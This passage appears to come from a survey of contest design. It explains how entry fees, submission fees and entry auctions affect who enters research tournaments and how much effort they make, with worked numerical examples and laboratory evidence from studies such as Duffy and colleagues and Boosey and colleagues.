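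A fee that is slightly too high does far more damage than one that is slightly too low. The sponsor collects most from A and B by charging just under 20.7. If B's unit cost turned out to be 1.3 instead of 1.2, B could afford only 18.9 and would leave. A would then win the prize with as little research as the rules allow. Still higher fees can leave a firm with higher costs than A as the only entrant. Above 29.8, this can happen with B if A believes that B will enter. Above 37.9, it can also happen with C.

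To set the fee safely, the sponsor has to know roughly how the firms' costs are spread, but not which firm has which cost. A sponsor that knows the three unit costs are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, but can't tell the firms apart, can charge any fee between 14.8 and 20.7 and be sure of getting the best two. If it could tell them apart, it could just invite A and B. A uniform fee is therefore most useful to a sponsor that knows its industry well but little about the individual firms.

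### Keeping the fees or adding them to the prize

If the organizer adds the fees to the prize instead of keeping them, as assumed so far, contestants have more to compete for and can afford a higher fee. Two equal contestants in a lottery contest would each pay 25 for a chance at a prize of 100. Adding those fees raises the prize to 150, for which they would each pay 37.5, and so on. The fee eventually settles at 50 and the prize at 200, when total effort is 100. If the organizer had kept the fees, total effort could not have exceeded 50.

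With only two potential contestants, any fee up to 50 raises effort if the money goes into the prize. When a fee also drives contestants away, effort rises only if the larger prize outweighs the loss of competition. Five equal contestants exert an effort of 80 when entry is free. If they can see who has entered, a fee of 20 leaves two of them competing for a prize of 140, and effort falls to 70. Effort returns to 80 at a fee of 30 and reaches 100 at a fee of 50.

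Fu and Lu asked whether an organizer with a fixed budget who wants as much effort as possible should charge entrants a fee and add it to the prize, or subsidize them out of the prize money. Each contestant pays a fixed cost to take part, which doesn't improve their chance of winning. The best design spends the whole budget and leaves contestants with no profit, so the value of their effort equals the budget minus their total cost of taking part. With a budget of 100 and a cost of 5 per entrant, two contestants together exert effort worth 90, while five would exert 75. Two is the best number because a lone contestant would make no effort.

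For a lottery contest with that budget and cost, the best fee is 40. The two fees raise the prize to 180, and each contestant spends 45 on effort. Each contestant's expected winnings minus effort are also 45, which just covers the fee and the cost of taking part. If taking part costs more than 25, two contestants would not enter for a prize of 100 even if entry were free, so the organizer should subsidize them. At a cost of 30, it should pay each of them 10 and offer a prize of 80, which gives a total effort of 40. Fu and Lu mention the US Department of Defense, which subsidizes military research by firms competing for its contracts.

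The best design changes slightly when contestants can't see who has entered. In *Contests with endogenous entry*, Fu, Jiao and Lu (2014) found an upper limit on expected effort that applies however much luck matters, as long as identical contestants behave alike. By the same accounting, if entrants make no profit, their effort is worth the budget times the chance that somebody enters, minus the expected total cost of taking part. With a budget of 100 and a cost of 5 per entrant, the limit is 90.25 for two potential contestants, who should each enter with probability 0.95, and 87.2 for three. The organizer can reach the limit by adjusting the fee or subsidy together with how reliably effort wins. It should also restrict the number of people it invites, because an extra potential entrant mostly adds to the cost of taking part.

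When contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', an entry fee screens out the weaker ones. Hammond, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Effort Supply with Prize-Augmenting Entry Fees*, studied an all-pay auction with such contestants, in which the organizer adds the fees to the prize. They found that the fee reduces entry but can make those who enter try harder, and that the fee that produces the most effort is above zero but finite.

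In a simple example, two people compete for a prize of 100. Each person's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a unit of effort costs 1 divided by ability. The weakest person who enters can win only if the other stays out, so they make no effort. If the organizer keeps the fees, a fee of 25 keeps out everyone with an ability below 0.25, because a person at that level has a 25 percent chance of winning 100 unopposed. If the organizer adds the fees to the prize, the limit falls to 0.20, because an unopposed entrant wins 125.

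| Fee | Expected total effort if the organizer keeps the fees | Expected total effort if it adds them to the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 25 | 28.1 | 44.8 |
| 50 | 16.7 | 49.4 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 50.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 43.2 |

Raising the fee always reduces effort when the organizer keeps the money. If the organizer adds the money to the prize instead, effort rises until the fee reaches about 77. Up to that point, the larger prize draws more additional effort from strong contestants than is lost when weak ones stay out. Beyond it, contestants stay out so often that an entrant frequently has no one to compete against.

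### Innovators who go round the tournament

A prize works only if innovators submit what they find. Ding and Wolfstetter studied a sponsor that cannot promise to ignore an innovator who stays outside the tournament and offers to sell directly. Hyatt, the inventor of celluloid, similarly passed up the billiards firm's prize.

The model has two innovators, who each pay for one attempt at an innovation that only the sponsor can use. If the innovator with the better result goes to the sponsor directly, the innovator and sponsor split the gain from the sale equally. Suppose entry is free and an innovation is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. With a prize of 6.25, an innovator submits any result worth up to 50 and tries to sell anything better outside the tournament, so the sponsor has to bargain for the most valuable results.

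Raising the prize solves this. Without an entry fee, the prize has to be 25, which is what an innovator with a result worth 100 could expect from withholding it and selling it to the sponsor after the tournament. The sponsor will by then own the rival's submission, worth 50 on average, so the better result is worth another 50 to the sponsor, and the innovator gets half of that.

A fee complicates the calculation because the rival may not have registered, in which case the sponsor would own no innovation. If it turned down the better innovation, it would have to buy the other one at half its value, so its alternative is worth only 25 on average. The better innovation is now worth an extra 75 to the sponsor, and the innovator's half of that is 37.5. To be sure that anyone who registers will submit, the sponsor has to offer a prize of 37.5, which is 50% more than without a fee.

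Innovators' ability to bypass the tournament also limits the fee. With a prize of 37.5, an innovator that registers wins 18.75 on average. If it stays out while its rival registers, it can still do the research and bargain with the sponsor, with an expected gain of 8.3. Each innovator will therefore pay at most 10.4 to register, and a higher fee pushes at least one of them out of the tournament.

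In this example, a sponsor that sets the right prize and fee gains more than it could without a fee. It pays a prize of 37.5, recovers 20.8 in fees and receives an innovation worth 66.7 on average, so it gains 50. The best tournament without a fee has a prize of 6.25 and gives the sponsor a gain of 43.2. Both gains assume that an attempt costs each innovator no more than 8.3. The fee does harm when the sponsor leaves the prize too low or charges too much.

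Ding and Wolfstetter also found that free entry can be better for the sponsor when most innovations are worth close to the maximum but the best is often well ahead of the second best. In one of their examples, free entry gives the sponsor a gain of at least 86.9, compared with 83.3 from this combination of fee and prize. When most results are valuable, a modest prize is enough to make innovators submit if both can. A sponsor that charges a fee also has to make registering worthwhile for them.

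The assumption that nobody else can use the innovation probably understates the problem. An innovator with other customers, as Hyatt had, will be harder to keep in the tournament, with or without a fee.

### Fees paid on submission

Some contests charge a fee when contestants submit their work. Whitmeyer (2021), in *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests*, gives the major film and music awards as examples. A submission fee is quite different from an entry fee because contestants already know how good their work is when they pay it.

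In Whitmeyer's model, contestants choose how much risk to take. Each starts with a project of the same value, which then rises and falls at random, and only the project's owner can see its current value. The owner can stop at any time and then decide whether to pay the fee and submit. A project that falls to zero cannot recover. The best submission wins, continuing costs nothing, and the sponsor does not value the fee revenue.

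Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100 with projects that start at a value of 50 and tend neither to improve nor to deteriorate. If submission is free, each contestant's final result is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With a submission fee of 20, each has a 20 percent chance of ending at zero and submitting nothing. Otherwise, its result is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 125. A poor project has too little chance of winning to justify the fee, so its owner does better to keep gambling until the project is either good enough to submit or worth nothing.

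The average result is still 50, because in this case taking risks doesn't change the average value of a project. But the better of the two results averages 73.3 instead of 66.7. Whitmeyer proved that a sponsor who cares only about the best result should always charge some submission fee, even if projects tend to deteriorate. A sponsor who cares about the average result should charge as much as possible if projects tend to improve, and nothing if they tend to deteriorate.

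An entry fee of 20 would have no such effect in this contest. Each contestant expects to win half the time, so both would pay the fee and then take the same risks as before.

The extra risk is a problem for a sponsor that needs at least one usable result. With free submission, there is practically no chance that both projects end at zero. A submission fee of 20 raises that chance to 4 percent. A fee of 50 raises the average of the better result to 83.3 but leaves the sponsor with nothing a quarter of the time.

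## Auctioning a limited number of places

With a fee of 14, firm C could enter the tournament while firm B, the better researcher, stayed out, because the sponsor had to accept any firm that paid. In an entry auction, the sponsor fixes the number of places and the bids determine the price, so B can outbid C.

Suppose the sponsor sells two places in a uniform-price auction, where both winners pay the highest losing bid. The bidders are firms A, B and C, whose unit research costs are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, and the tournament prize is 100. If the firms know one another's costs, B will pay up to 20.7 to compete against A, while C will pay only 14.8. A and B therefore win and pay 14.8 each. The sponsor collects 29.6, less than the 41.3 the best possible fee would have raised, but it can run the auction without knowing the firms' costs.

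Firms usually know their own costs much better than their rivals', and an ordinary auction can then fail to pick the strongest.

### Why a strong firm may bid no more than a weak one

*Auctioning Capacity* (McAfee 1998) uses a tournament about birthdays to illustrate the problem. People bid for two places, and the two highest bidders enter, each paying the third-highest bid. The entrant whose birthday falls later in the year then wins $10.

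No set of bids both ranks people correctly, with people born later in the year bidding more, and leaves nobody wanting to change their bid. Suppose the bids do rank people correctly. A slightly higher bid then matters only if the bidder would otherwise have narrowly lost to someone with almost the same birthday. In that case the other entrant was born even later in the year, so the bidder pays for a place and wins nothing. This applies to practically every birthday, even one as late as 20 December, so everyone should bid zero. But if everyone bid zero, someone born on 20 December could secure a place by bidding a penny and would very probably win the $10.

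In a research tournament, even the weaker entrant has some chance of winning, so a place is worth something to it. Fullerton and McAfee showed that in a uniform-price auction that ranks firms correctly, each firm bids what a place would be worth to it as the weakest entrant. A low-cost firm therefore bids as if the other entrants had even lower costs. Its own low cost raises its bid, but assuming stronger rivals lowers it.

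These two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose there are two places, a prize P, and unit costs spread evenly from zero upwards. A firm with unit cost c that faces a rival with unit cost x expects a profit of P(x/(c+x))². It bids as if x were below c, with every value from 0 to c equally likely, so its bid is the average

B(c) = P · (1/c) ∫₀ᶜ (x/(c+x))² dx.

Measuring the rival's cost as a fraction of the firm's own, t = x/c, turns this into

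B = P ∫₀¹ (t/(1+t))² dt = P ∫₀¹ [1 − 2/(1+t) + 1/(1+t)²] dt = P(1 − 2 ln 2 + ½) ≈ 0.114P.

The bid does not depend on the firm's own cost. With a prize of 100, a firm with a unit cost of 0.1 and a firm with a unit cost of 0.9 would both bid 11.4. The first firm is nine times as efficient as the second, but it also assumes a rival nine times as efficient as the one the second firm assumes, and profit depends only on the ratio between a firm's cost and its rival's.

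The calculation rules out any equilibrium in which the two best firms always win, but a sponsor that ran this auction would probably not see identical bids. If every firm bid 11.4 and the sponsor drew lots, an entrant would face a typical rival instead of a stronger one. Every firm except the weakest possible would then value a place at more than 11.4 and would raise its bid.

Letting each winner pay its own bid doesn't help. In this example the formula for that auction also gives 11.4 for every firm.

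### When bids do fall with cost

Fullerton and McAfee found the condition under which a uniform-price auction works. Let H(c) be the chance that a firm's unit cost is below c, and h(c) the density of costs at c. Lower-cost firms bid more if the ratio

c · h(c) / H(c)

falls as c rises. The ratio is roughly the percentage by which the number of cheaper firms grows when c rises by 1 percent. For costs spread evenly from zero it is always 1, which is why the bids were flat.

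If costs are instead spread evenly between 1 and 2, the ratio is c/(c−1), which falls as c rises. With a prize of 100 and two places, a firm with a cost of 1 bids 25, one with a cost of 1.5 bids 20.6, and one with a cost of 2 bids 18.3, so the auction picks the firms with the lowest costs. Assuming that its rival is stronger barely reduces the bid of a firm with a cost close to 1, because no rival can be much stronger.

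The condition fails when a few leaders are well ahead of everyone else. Suppose one firm in ten is a leader with a unit cost close to 1, and the rest are followers with unit costs close to 2, with small differences inside each group. The best follower has to assume that its rival is a leader, so it values a place at 11.1. The worst follower assumes only that its rival is better than itself, which is true of every other firm, so it values a place at 23.6. Among the followers, the worse firms would therefore bid more.

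The sponsor loses little from this mistake because the followers are nearly alike. The failure is more serious when firms' costs vary widely, as they do if the best firms can have costs near zero.

McAfee also describes a "shakeout" auction, in which the seller issues more licences than the market can support, so the least efficient holder goes out of business. A bidder that assumes it is the weakest entrant expects to fail, so it faces the same problem as the bidders in the birthday tournament. Selling one place too many can therefore spoil the selection of all the entrants.

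### Firms that already hold an innovation

In Fullerton and McAfee's second case, all firms have the same research costs but start with innovations that may differ in quality. Contestants learn the quality of their rivals' innovations after entering. If nobody can do further research, the firm with the best initial innovation wins.

The auction still fails when firms can do research. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each draw costs 10 and is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. If the better of the two starting innovations is worth more than about 90.5, neither firm does research, because beating it is too unlikely to justify the cost. If it is worth between 70.4 and 90.5, only the trailing firm does research. If it is worth less than 70.4, both do.

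A firm that starts with an innovation worth 95 has to bid as if its rival held a better one. In that situation, neither firm would do any research and the first would be certain to lose, so it bids nothing. A firm that starts with an innovation worth 40 might still catch up with its rival, so it makes a positive bid. The strongest firms would therefore bid the least. Fullerton and McAfee proved that a uniform-price auction cannot reliably select the best contestants in this case.

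### Making every bidder pay

Their remedy is an all-pay entry auction. The sponsor announces the number of places and a small interim prize for each firm that wins a place. Every firm submits a bid and pays it, whether or not it gets a place. The highest bidders receive the places and the interim prizes, and then compete for the main prize as usual.

In a uniform-price auction, a firm bids the most it will pay for a place. In an all-pay auction, every firm pays its bid, and a higher bid improves its chance of getting a place. A firm raises its bid until a further improvement in that chance is no longer worth the extra money. Against the same rivals, a stronger firm earns more from a place, so it gains more from each improvement and bids more. A place never has negative value, and the interim prize makes its value positive, so bids always rise with strength.

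In the flat-bid example, suppose five firms bid for two places and the interim prize is 1. Winning a place as the weakest entrant is now worth 12.4 to any firm, with 11.4 coming from the tournament and 1 from the interim prize. A firm's equilibrium bid is 12.4 times its chance of getting a place, which is the chance that at most one of its four rivals has a lower cost. The table gives the bids for five firms with costs between 0 and 1.

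| Unit cost | Chance of getting a place | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 11.7 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 8% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.05 |

The bids now rank the firms, and the two best get in. The other three pay a total of 5.0 and get nothing. On average over all the costs that five such firms might have, losing bidders pay about 29 percent of the money.

The sponsor collects 24.7 in bids on average and pays out 2 in interim prizes, so it keeps 22.7, or 11.4 per place. Fullerton and McAfee proved that this method costs the sponsor the same on average as a uniform-price auction, whenever the uniform-price auction works. The size of the interim prize does not affect that cost, because firms raise their bids by the amount they expect to get back.

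However, an auction can sort the firms without raising any money. With an interim prize of $1, nobody in the birthday tournament bids more than $1. The sponsor collects $2 on average and pays back $2 in interim prizes, so it raises nothing overall. The bids pick the two latest birthdays, but the winner still keeps at least $10 once its bid and interim prize are counted. When the weakest entrant has no chance of winning the tournament, a sponsor should not count on entry money to fund the main prize.

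The obvious difficulty is that the losers pay too. McAfee lists "payment without permit" as an undesirable political property of the all-pay auction, and a public agency would find it hard to defend keeping 3.9 from a firm it had turned away. Giebe suggests a less provocative equivalent, in which the sponsor asks firms for detailed proposals or prototypes and admits the firms that submit the best ones. The losers still bear the cost of their bids, but they spend the money on preparation, and the sponsor can reimburse part of it. The sponsor gives up the revenue, so the method suits one that wants good contestants more than it wants their money.

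### When an ordinary auction works

Giebe reached a much more favourable conclusion about ordinary auctions. In his model, abler firms start with more free draws, but every entrant ends up with the same total number of draws. An abler rival therefore saves money on research but is no harder to beat, so a firm can work out what a place is worth without guessing whom it will face.

In the earlier example, five firms had 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 free draws, further draws cost 1 each, and taking part cost 3. With two places and a prize of 100, each entrant ends up with 25 draws and wins half the time. The most able firm buys 15 draws, so a place is worth 50 − 15 − 3 = 32 to it. The others value a place at 31, 30, 29 and 28. In a uniform-price auction, each firm can do no better than bid its own value, whatever the others bid. The two most able firms win and pay 30 each, leaving them profits of 2 and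 1.

According to the version of the paper published in 2014, Giebe's result holds if effort and ability are perfect substitutes. Firms must also have a reason to do some work after entering. If one of the two entrants had 30 free draws, it would buy no more, and it would be harder to beat than a firm that stopped at 25. A rival with 10 free draws would then expect a profit of 27.5 instead of 32, so the value of a place would again depend on who else got in. A larger prize avoids this by making additional draws worthwhile for everyone.

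The ordinary auction works when a firm's head start consists of free draws but fails when it is a starting innovation. Free draws represent expertise, and a rival with less expertise can make up for it by doing more research. A starting innovation has a known quality, which may be so high that no rival would try to beat it. A sponsor can often tell which kind of head start firms have by asking whether the strongest ones have better teams or finished prototypes.

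The case is harder when one firm gets more research out of every pound, as in Fullerton and McAfee's first model. That firm does more research than its rivals and wins more often, so every firm cares who else enters. Most differences between research firms are probably at least partly of this kind, so a sponsor should treat Giebe's result as a special case, as he does.

### Why the number of places should come first

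Giebe advises sponsors to decide how many places to sell before looking at the bids. Otherwise, a firm that is about to lose can sometimes change the sponsor's decision, even if firms submit a separate bid for each possible number of places.

Suppose the same five firms can enter, but taking part costs 6 and the sponsor wants 50 draws in total. If the firms bid honestly, the net cost is 46 with two places and 47 with three, so the sponsor chooses two and the third firm stays out. Its bid of 27 sets the price that the two winners pay. If it instead bids 25 for one of two places, the fourth firm's bid of 26 sets the price, and the net cost of two places rises to 48. The sponsor then chooses three places, and the third firm pays 9.3 for a place it values at 10.3, making a profit of 1. The sponsor can remove this incentive to underbid by announcing the number of places in advance.

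### What bids tell later rivals

The entrants will compete against each other after the auction, so each cares what its rivals infer from its bid. A firm works hardest against a rival it believes to be its equal. Strong firms therefore gain by appearing even stronger, and weak firms by appearing even weaker.

If firms A and C are the two entrants and know each other's costs, C does 14.8 units of research and A expects a profit of 37.9. If A's bid led C to believe that A's unit cost was 0.5 instead of 1.0, C would cut its research to 11.3 units, and A's expected profit would rise to 44.0. C would gain by seeming weaker. If A believed that C's unit cost was 3 instead of 1.6, A would do 18.8 units instead of 23.7, and C's expected profit would rise from 14.8 to 20.5. But C profits from a low bid only if it still wins a place, which limits how weak it can pretend to be.

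In a uniform-price auction, a strong firm can exaggerate its bid at little cost because a winner pays the highest losing bid regardless of its own, whereas in an all-pay entry auction the firm pays every extra pound it bids. Rivals who expect firms to exaggerate will discount the bids they see, but the bids may no longer rank the firms correctly. A very high published bid may also lead another firm that won a place to give up before the research starts, leaving the sponsor with too few contestants.

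Fullerton and McAfee avoid the problem by assuming that entrants learn one another's costs before they choose how much research to do. Giebe considers this reasonable where firms know each other well enough to infer those costs from a list of entrants' names. In his own model, entrants don't need this information, because each one's best amount of research is the same whatever its rivals' abilities. The 2014 version confirms that this holds whether or not the sponsor reveals those abilities. Giebe does not want to downplay signalling, however, because when an auction also sets the final reward, his model can have other equilibria in which signalling matters.

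Outside that model, a sponsor is usually safest keeping the bids secret and publishing only the winners' names. Firms then gain nothing by distorting their bids to mislead each other, but entrants who don't know each other must guess how strong their opponents are.

### Auctions at the end of the tournament

An entry auction decides who competes. Some sponsors instead hold an auction after the research, with contestants competing on quality and price, as in Che and Gale's model. *Using Auctions To Reward Tournament Winners* (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, 2002) compared this method with a fixed prize in theory and in the laboratory. The experiments supported the prediction that the auction would generally reduce what the sponsor spends on the prize.

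The saving is not guaranteed. *Fixed-prize tournaments versus first-price auctions in innovation contests* (Schöttner, 2005) showed that a sponsor that cannot charge for entry may do better with a fixed prize than with a first-price auction when luck plays a large part in research. Luck can leave one firm with a much better innovation than its rival, and that firm can then ask a high price in an auction.

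If the sponsor also auctions the places, it may not matter whether it offers a fixed prize or holds an auction at the end. In Giebe's model, both methods lead to the same research and cost the sponsor the same. Suppose there are two places, a draw costs 10, and an innovation is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1,000. The best fixed prize is 180. An auction at the end pays the winner 163.6 on average, which saves the sponsor 16.4. But firms expect the lower payment, so each pays 8.2 less for its place, which cancels the saving.

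### Choosing between a fee and an auction

A sponsor can settle the method by working through these steps.

1. If the firms are much alike and the sponsor can estimate their profit from competing, charge a fee. The same applies if it has no right to turn away a firm that pays. The sponsor needs a fairly accurate figure, since a fee that is slightly too high can empty the tournament.
2. If the firms differ in ways the sponsor can't measure, fix the number of places, which will often be two, and hold an auction. The sponsor should announce the number before anyone bids.
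3. Use a uniform-price auction if the stronger firms mainly have more expertise, which others could match by doing more research. The prize must be large enough that every entrant will do some work. Bidders need to know only their own position.
4. If the stronger firms do research more cheaply, a uniform-price auction is still suitable when even the best firms are only a little better than those just behind them. The sponsor and the bidders need to know how costs are spread across the industry, though not which firm has which cost.
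5. Use an all-pay entry auction with a small interim prize if costs vary widely in proportion, if some firms already hold strong innovations, or if the weakest entrant is almost bound to fail. The sponsor needs no information about costs, but it does need the authority to keep the losers' money. Bidders need to know how many rivals they have and how strength is spread among them.
6. If keeping the losers' money is out of the question, choose entrants by their proposals or prototypes and forgo the revenue. When the firms competing for the last place are nearly alike, a uniform-price auction that sometimes picks the wrong one may be good enough.

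## How people respond to entry charges in laboratory experiments

In laboratory contests, people often pay more for a place than it is worth, whereas the advice so far assumes that they work out its value and never pay more than that. A higher charge still keeps some people out, but those who enter spend much more than predicted, and total effort can remain high even at charges predicted to nearly eliminate it.

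### Six fees for the same prize

Duffy and colleagues tested their model on 120 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, 48 of whom competed in pairs and 72 in groups of three. Each student played six contests for a prize of 100 points, with fees of 0, 11, 25, 40, 70 and 110. The fees rose from contest to contest in half of the sessions and fell in the other half. The computer formed new groups at random for every contest.

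At the start of each contest, each student received 120 points plus enough to cover the fee. Students who stayed out kept all of it, while those who entered gave up the fee and then bid between 0 and 120 points in a lottery contest, without knowing who else had entered. At the end, the computer picked one of the six contests for payment at 10 cents a point, so the 100-point prize was worth $10.

The table gives the results, with the predictions in brackets.

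| Fee | Two contestants: share entering | Two: mean bid | Three contestants: share entering | Three: mean bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% (100%) | 43.5 (25.0) | 82% (100%) | 41.6 (22.2) |
| 11 | 88% (100%) | 46.9 (25.0) | 81% (100%) | 44.1 (22.2) |
| 25 | 73% (100%) | 43.4 (25.0) | 71% (70%) | 42.4 (21.4) |
| 40 | 60% (80%) | 43.3 (20.0) | 69% (50%) | 39.2 (18.1) |
| 70 | 50% (40%) | 39.4 (10.0) | 44% (22%) | 36.1 (9.6) |
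| 110 | 19% (0%) | 53.7 (none) | 18% (0%) | 42.6 (none) |

Entry fell as the fee rose, as the model predicts. But fewer students entered than predicted when the fee was low, and more than predicted when it was high. Ordinary mistakes account for part of this, because they can only lower entry when the model predicts that everyone enters and can only raise it when the model predicts that no one does.

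In groups of three with a fee of 40, 69 percent entered, although the predicted rate was 50 percent. Mistakes don't explain the difference, because someone who decides at random also enters half the time. If both rivals entered 69 percent of the time and bid the average of 39, even the best possible bid, about 15, lost 26 points on average after the fee. Almost one student in five paid the fee of 110, although it exceeded the prize and guaranteed a loss of at least 10 points.

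Entrants overbid at every fee, and their average bids fell only slightly as the fee rose from 11 to 70. This fall is evidence against the explanation that people bid high to win back what they have paid, because average bids would then have risen with the fee.

Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. In the groups of three, students facing a fee of 40 behaved roughly as if winning were worth 184 points instead of 100. At that value, a bid of 39 is sensible and an entrant expects to make 47 before the fee, enough to justify paying 40. The same calculation for free entry gives 186. But this explanation doesn't fit the pairs, whose bids at a fee of 40 make sense only if winning was worth almost 290. People who valued it that much would all have entered, and only 60 percent did.

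### How much the fee reduced total effort

The organizer's income in this experiment is the bids plus the fees, so total effort is income minus fees. The next table compares total effort with the prediction.

| Fee | Two contestants: observed | Two: predicted | Three contestants: observed | Three: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 50 | 102 | 67 |
| 11 | 82 | 50 | 106 | 67 |
| 25 | 63 | 50 | 90 | 45 |
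| 40 | 53 | 32 | 82 | 27 |
| 70 | 39 | 8 | 49 | 6 |
| 110 | 20 | 0 | 23 | 0 |

With three contestants, the model predicts that a fee of 40 will cut total effort by 59 percent. In the laboratory, the fee cut effort by about 20 percent, leaving it higher than the model predicts with no fee. The model also predicts that a fee of about 22 will bring effort down to 49, but in the laboratory this took a fee of 70.

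The pairs came closer to the prediction. Raising their fee from 0 to 40 lowered effort by about a third, much as expected, although effort started higher than predicted. A fee of 25, which was predicted to have no effect, reduced the pairs' effort by about a fifth because a quarter of the students stayed out.

A designer who wants less spending also has to decide whether to count the fees. In the groups of three, the fee of 40 lowered effort from 102 to 82 but raised total outlay from 102 to 165. The prize was worth only 100, so together the contestants lost heavily. The higher outlay doesn't matter if the designer only wants to limit the effects of effort, such as the use of scientists' time, but it makes matters worse if the aim is to protect contestants from heavy losses.

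An organizer that keeps both bids and fees can earn more than theory predicts. With three contestants, its income should have peaked at about 100 with a fee of 11, but it peaked at 165 with a fee of 40. With two, income should have peaked at 100 with a fee of 25, but the highest income was 109 with a fee of 70. Duffy and colleagues could not distinguish that income statistically from the income at fees of 11, 25 or 40. They suggest treating the theoretical fee as a lower bound. That advice suits the organizer of a songwriting competition much better than a research sponsor, who needs contestants to come back.

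### Which people a fee keeps out

A fee is supposed to keep out weak contestants, but these students did not differ in ability, so the fee selected entrants on other traits.

The smallest fee deterred the students who spent least. In the pairs, students who entered when entry was free but not at a fee of 11 had bid an average of 11.5, about a quarter of the overall average. Among students who entered both contests, the mean bid fell slightly, from 48.7 to 46.5. The overall average rose mainly because the cautious bidders stayed out. Total effort rose slightly because five students who had stayed out of the free contest entered at a fee of 11 and bid about 49 on average.

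Students who described themselves as willing to take risks entered more often and bid more. *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019) describes a study by Eriksson, Teyssier and Villeval (2009) that found similar selection. People could choose between a tournament and payment by results. Those who chose the tournament tended to be less averse to risk, and they worked harder on average than people assigned to it. A designer who charges for entry to reduce spending in a contest may therefore be left with the people most inclined to spend.

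Students who thought more carefully adjusted their bids to the fee much more as the model predicts. Duffy and colleagues gave everyone four questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Among students who got at least three right, the estimated bid in pairs fell from about 37 with no fee to 10 at a fee of 70, and in groups of three it fell from 41 to 14. The predicted bid at that fee is about 10 for both group sizes. The other students lowered their bids by only about 2 points. Getting the questions right made no clear difference to whether a student entered.

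### Telling entrants how many rivals they have

In the contests above, entrants bid without knowing how many others had paid. Boosey and colleagues tested whether that matters. Their 216 students at Florida State University formed fixed groups of six and played 41 rounds for a prize of 120 points. The experimenters paid anyone who stayed out either 6 or 48 points, instead of charging entrants a fee. To someone who cares only about money, giving up 48 points to enter is the same as paying a fee of 48.

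After all six members had decided whether to enter, half of the groups learned the number of entrants before choosing their effort. The other groups never learned it. In theory, disclosure changes neither the chance of entry nor expected total effort. Entrants who know the number should spend more when they have few rivals and less when they have many, but these differences average out.

The table shows behaviour in rounds 26 to 40, after entry had settled down. Total effort is the share entering times the mean effort, for a group of six.

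| Payment for staying out | Number of entrants | Share entering | Mean effort of an entrant | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Predicted, either way | 77% | 19.9 | 92 |
| 6 | Disclosed | 57% | 35.4 | 122 |
| 6 | Secret | 48% | 44.6 | 128 |
| 48 | Predicted, either way | 23% | 20.5 | 29 |
| 48 | Disclosed | 37% | 45.7 | 102 |
| 48 | Secret | 36% | 28.9 | 62 |

The higher charge should have reduced total effort by more than two thirds. Effort fell by half when the number of entrants was secret, but by only 16 percent when the number was public, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

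The difference comes mostly from rounds with two or three entrants. A student who had given up 48 points and then learned that there was only one rival put in almost 70 points, more than twice the predicted 30. Putting in 70 points for an even chance of winning 120 loses 10 points on average, besides the 48 already given up. Boosey and colleagues explain the overbidding by the pleasure of winning combined with regret, since people who have given up a good alternative badly want entry to have been the right decision. With more rivals, that hope fades and people overbid less. Students who learned that they were alone sensibly put in nothing in 34 of 35 cases.

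Keeping the number of entrants secret restrained spending more because an entrant who may have no rival has good reason to hold back. A designer using a high charge to restrain spending should therefore keep the number secret if possible, while a sponsor who wants more research should publish it. At the low charge, disclosing the number makes little difference.

In all four versions of the experiment, entry was closer to 50 percent than predicted. Boosey and colleagues fitted a model in which people usually choose the better option but make random errors. It gives entry rates of about 53 percent for the low charge and 36 percent for the high one, both close to the observed rates. But it wrongly predicts that, with the high charge, entrants will put about as much effort into secret contests as into public ones.

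Under secrecy, these students overspent less than Duffy and colleagues' students did. A charge of 48 for a prize of 120 is proportionally the same as a fee of 40 for a prize of 100, but entrants in the secret contests overspent by about 40 percent, while the Irvine students bid more than twice the predicted amount. The Irvine students met each fee only once, so lack of practice may be one reason. It probably isn't the main one, since the other students' mean effort over all 40 rounds was 31.6, not much above the 28.9 of the last 15. Duffy and colleagues point to the framing, since paying a fee may feel different from passing up a payment of the same size.

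### Unequal contestants, and fees that go into the prize

Real contestants differ in strength, and two experiments include such differences. In one of them, Anderson and Stafford (2003) gave contestants different costs of effort. As Boosey and colleagues describe it, people first chose whether to pay a fee to enter. After learning who had entered, the entrants competed in a lottery contest. Higher fees discouraged entry, and entrants overspent in every version of the experiment. Duffy and colleagues add that both the fee and the differences in cost reduced effort, as the theory predicts.

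Hammond and colleagues tested their all-pay auction, in which the fees go into the prize, on pairs of contestants with different abilities. They compared three conditions: no fee, the fee that should produce the most effort, and three times that fee. Duffy and colleagues report that the middle fee did produce the most effort.

The two experiments are compatible, even though Duffy and colleagues found that the best fee was far above the theoretical one. Their organizer keeps the fees as income, so when too many people pay a high fee, its income rises even if effort falls. The fee that maximized effort in their experiment was 11 or less, about what theory predicts. Hammond and colleagues' organizer returns the fees as prize money and gains only from effort. Together, the experiments suggest that the theory predicts the fee that maximizes effort better than the one that maximizes income.

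When the terms of entry change, people in these experiments generally respond in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012) found the same when they varied the prize instead of the charge. Their contestants entered one after another and could see how many had entered before them. Boosey and colleagues report that entry and effort both rose with the prize, but were higher than predicted when the prize was small and lower than predicted when it was large.

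### Prices after a licence auction

An auction might also change how the winners treat each other. Economists usually argue that it can't, because the cost of a licence doesn't change the most profitable price to charge. Offerman and Potters (2006) tested this argument in *Does Auctioning of Entry Licences Induce Collusion?*

They had described their basic design four years earlier in *Een prijs van veilen*, an article in the Dutch economics magazine ESB. The 80 participants were in groups of four, and each group had places for two sellers in a market. The sellers had identical costs and set their own prices. Everyone first practised for ten periods, during which prices settled towards 60, the level that game theory predicts. A lottery then assigned the two places for free in ten of the groups, while the two highest bidders bought them in the other ten.

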